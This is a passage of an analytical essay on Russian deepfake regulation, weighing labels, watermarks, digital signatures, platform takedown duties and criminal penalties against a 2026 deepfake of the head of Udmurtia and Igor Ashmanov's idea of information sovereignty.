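Watermarking can also fail when the signal is strong. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can switch off the step that adds the watermark, or pick a model that never had one. Someone who learns the secret pattern can add it to genuine footage to get the footage dismissed as fake. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a particular tool made the file, provided the pattern has stayed secret, but a missing watermark is hardly any evidence of how the file was made.

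### The head of Udmurtia and the oil depot

On 27 July 2026, the day after the date on the AI law, Moskva 24 (2026) reported a deepfake in which the head of Udmurtia, a Russian republic, talked about damage to an oil depot. The regional management centre, a local government office, confirmed that neural networks had produced the video. Moskva 24 blamed "fraudsters" in its headline, though a false report about an oil depot seems better suited to spreading alarm than to stealing money. Whoever made the video may be anonymous and abroad, as is common with such clips.

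A duty to add a visible label would not have stopped this author, who wanted viewers to think the video was real. It might even have helped the author, because viewers used to seeing labels on AI videos may take an unlabelled one as genuine. If the duty extended to reposting, the people who could be fined would be residents who forwarded the clip in good faith, and they are the wrong people to punish.

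A watermark would have helped only if the author had used a tool that adds one and the mark had survived being shared through the messaging apps. A platform could then have flagged the clip automatically within seconds, wherever the author was. This might catch a careless prankster, but a competent propagandist would choose a tool that doesn't add one, and Russia has little power to enforce its law on foreign developers.

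Marking authentic material would have been more useful here than in most cases, because a governor's office publishes its own announcements. The office could have attached a digital signature to each one, a code calculated from the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, and changing a single frame makes the check fail. Residents who knew that every real announcement had a signature would have had a reason to doubt one without it. They would also have needed the habit of checking for signatures and software that shows them. The method does not help a witness who films a real fire at the depot on a phone, and it may make that witness easier to dismiss.

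The platform duty in the new law would have made no difference, because it was not yet in force and only obliges large platforms to offer a label that this author would not have used. A stronger duty, to remove or flag a deepfake soon after a complaint, is the one measure that could have limited the damage without anyone finding the author. But somebody has to decide that the video is fake, and in Udmurtia a regional office did so for a video of the region's own leader. The office was presumably right, but the same procedure would let officials remove a genuine recording that embarrassed them. An independent check and a quick right of appeal would reduce that risk. Even if an office or platform correctly identified a video as synthetic, residents would still not know whether the depot was damaged.

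The deterrent effect of a criminal penalty depends as much on the chance of capture as on the length of the sentence. With a one in a hundred chance of capture, a two-year term amounts to about a week in prison on average, and doubling the term adds only another week. If the person who made a deepfake is in a country that will not extradite suspects, the chance of capture is close to zero and the penalty has almost no deterrent effect. It would be more effective against a gang inside Russia that uses deepfakes for theft, because the police can trace the bank transfers.

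An aggravating factor also applies only when there is an underlying crime. The lawyer Boris Gerasin told RT on 25 September 2026 that Russian law has no direct ban on deepfakes, although the Civil Code limits their use. The governor could perhaps sue over the use of his image, if he knew whom to sue. To bring a criminal case, prosecutors would need another offence, such as fraud or spreading "fake news". If the bill extended to the "fake news" laws, it would add years to sentences under rules that are already vague enough to allow political prosecutions.

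### What information sovereignty favours

Ashmanov has not, as far as the search shows, ranked these tools. What follows is inference from his theory of information sovereignty.

Labels have a low priority in that theory. A label shows how a video was made, whereas Ashmanov is mainly concerned with who is behind it and what it does to the audience. A foreign broadcast filmed with an ordinary camera needs no label but could still be an attack in his sense, as could a prominently labelled foreign deepfake if it made people laugh at their government.

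Watermarks fit somewhat better, but only if Russia controls them. Detecting a watermark requires knowing its pattern, so if foreign companies hold the patterns for the most popular models, Russian authorities would depend on those companies to identify fakes. A national watermark would avoid this dependence, but foreign propagandists would have no reason to use it. It would mainly identify the output of Russian models, possibly down to the individual user, which might be an advantage for a government that wants to watch its critics.

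A strong duty on platforms, which the July 2026 law leaves out, is the tool closest to Ashmanov's theory. Such a duty would give the state control over the channel and work even when the author is abroad. It would also create demand for the kind of monitoring Kribrum sells. Punishing authors would fit his call to apply ordinary laws to information. His July 2026 criticism of technical answers to social problems suggests he would not favour technical controls, though that criticism may not extend to deepfakes.

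Russian officials have linked AI rules to sovereignty more openly. On 8 December 2025, the day before Ashmanov spoke to Putin, the Duma's speaker Vyacheslav Volodin recommended studying China's regulation. According to Interfax's *State Duma speaker proposes studying China's AI regulation practices* (2025), he said that the Chinese "have managed to protect their sovereignty" and that they protect citizens from destructive content. China uses labels for this purpose. Since September 2025 it has required visible labels and machine-readable marks, and platforms must check for them. Labelling is therefore compatible with sovereignty if the state can make platforms enforce the labels.

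Russia's law kept the provisions on sovereignty but made labelling optional. It defines a "sovereign" model as one developed entirely in Russia from Russian components, while a "national" model may include foreign ones. The servers and data for both must be in Russia, and the government may decide where only such models are allowed, as Meduza explains. The March draft had required national models to be fully Russian too, according to www1.ru. Loosening that requirement is consistent with Ashmanov's view that Russia will not catch up with the United States. These rules may reduce dependence on foreign software, but they would not have stopped the Udmurtia video, because its author could have used any model.

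Russia can enforce liability against an author abroad only if another state cooperates. Vesti reported that Ernest Chernukhin, an official in the Russian foreign ministry's department for international information security, told TASS in November 2026 that international law should regulate deepfakes of "our minister", Sergei Lavrov, and that no such regulation yet exists. A treaty of that kind would also have to cover the pro-Kremlin deepfakes of Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender. It would depend on help from the police of the countries that Ashmanov regards as the attackers, and Russia would have to offer them the same help.
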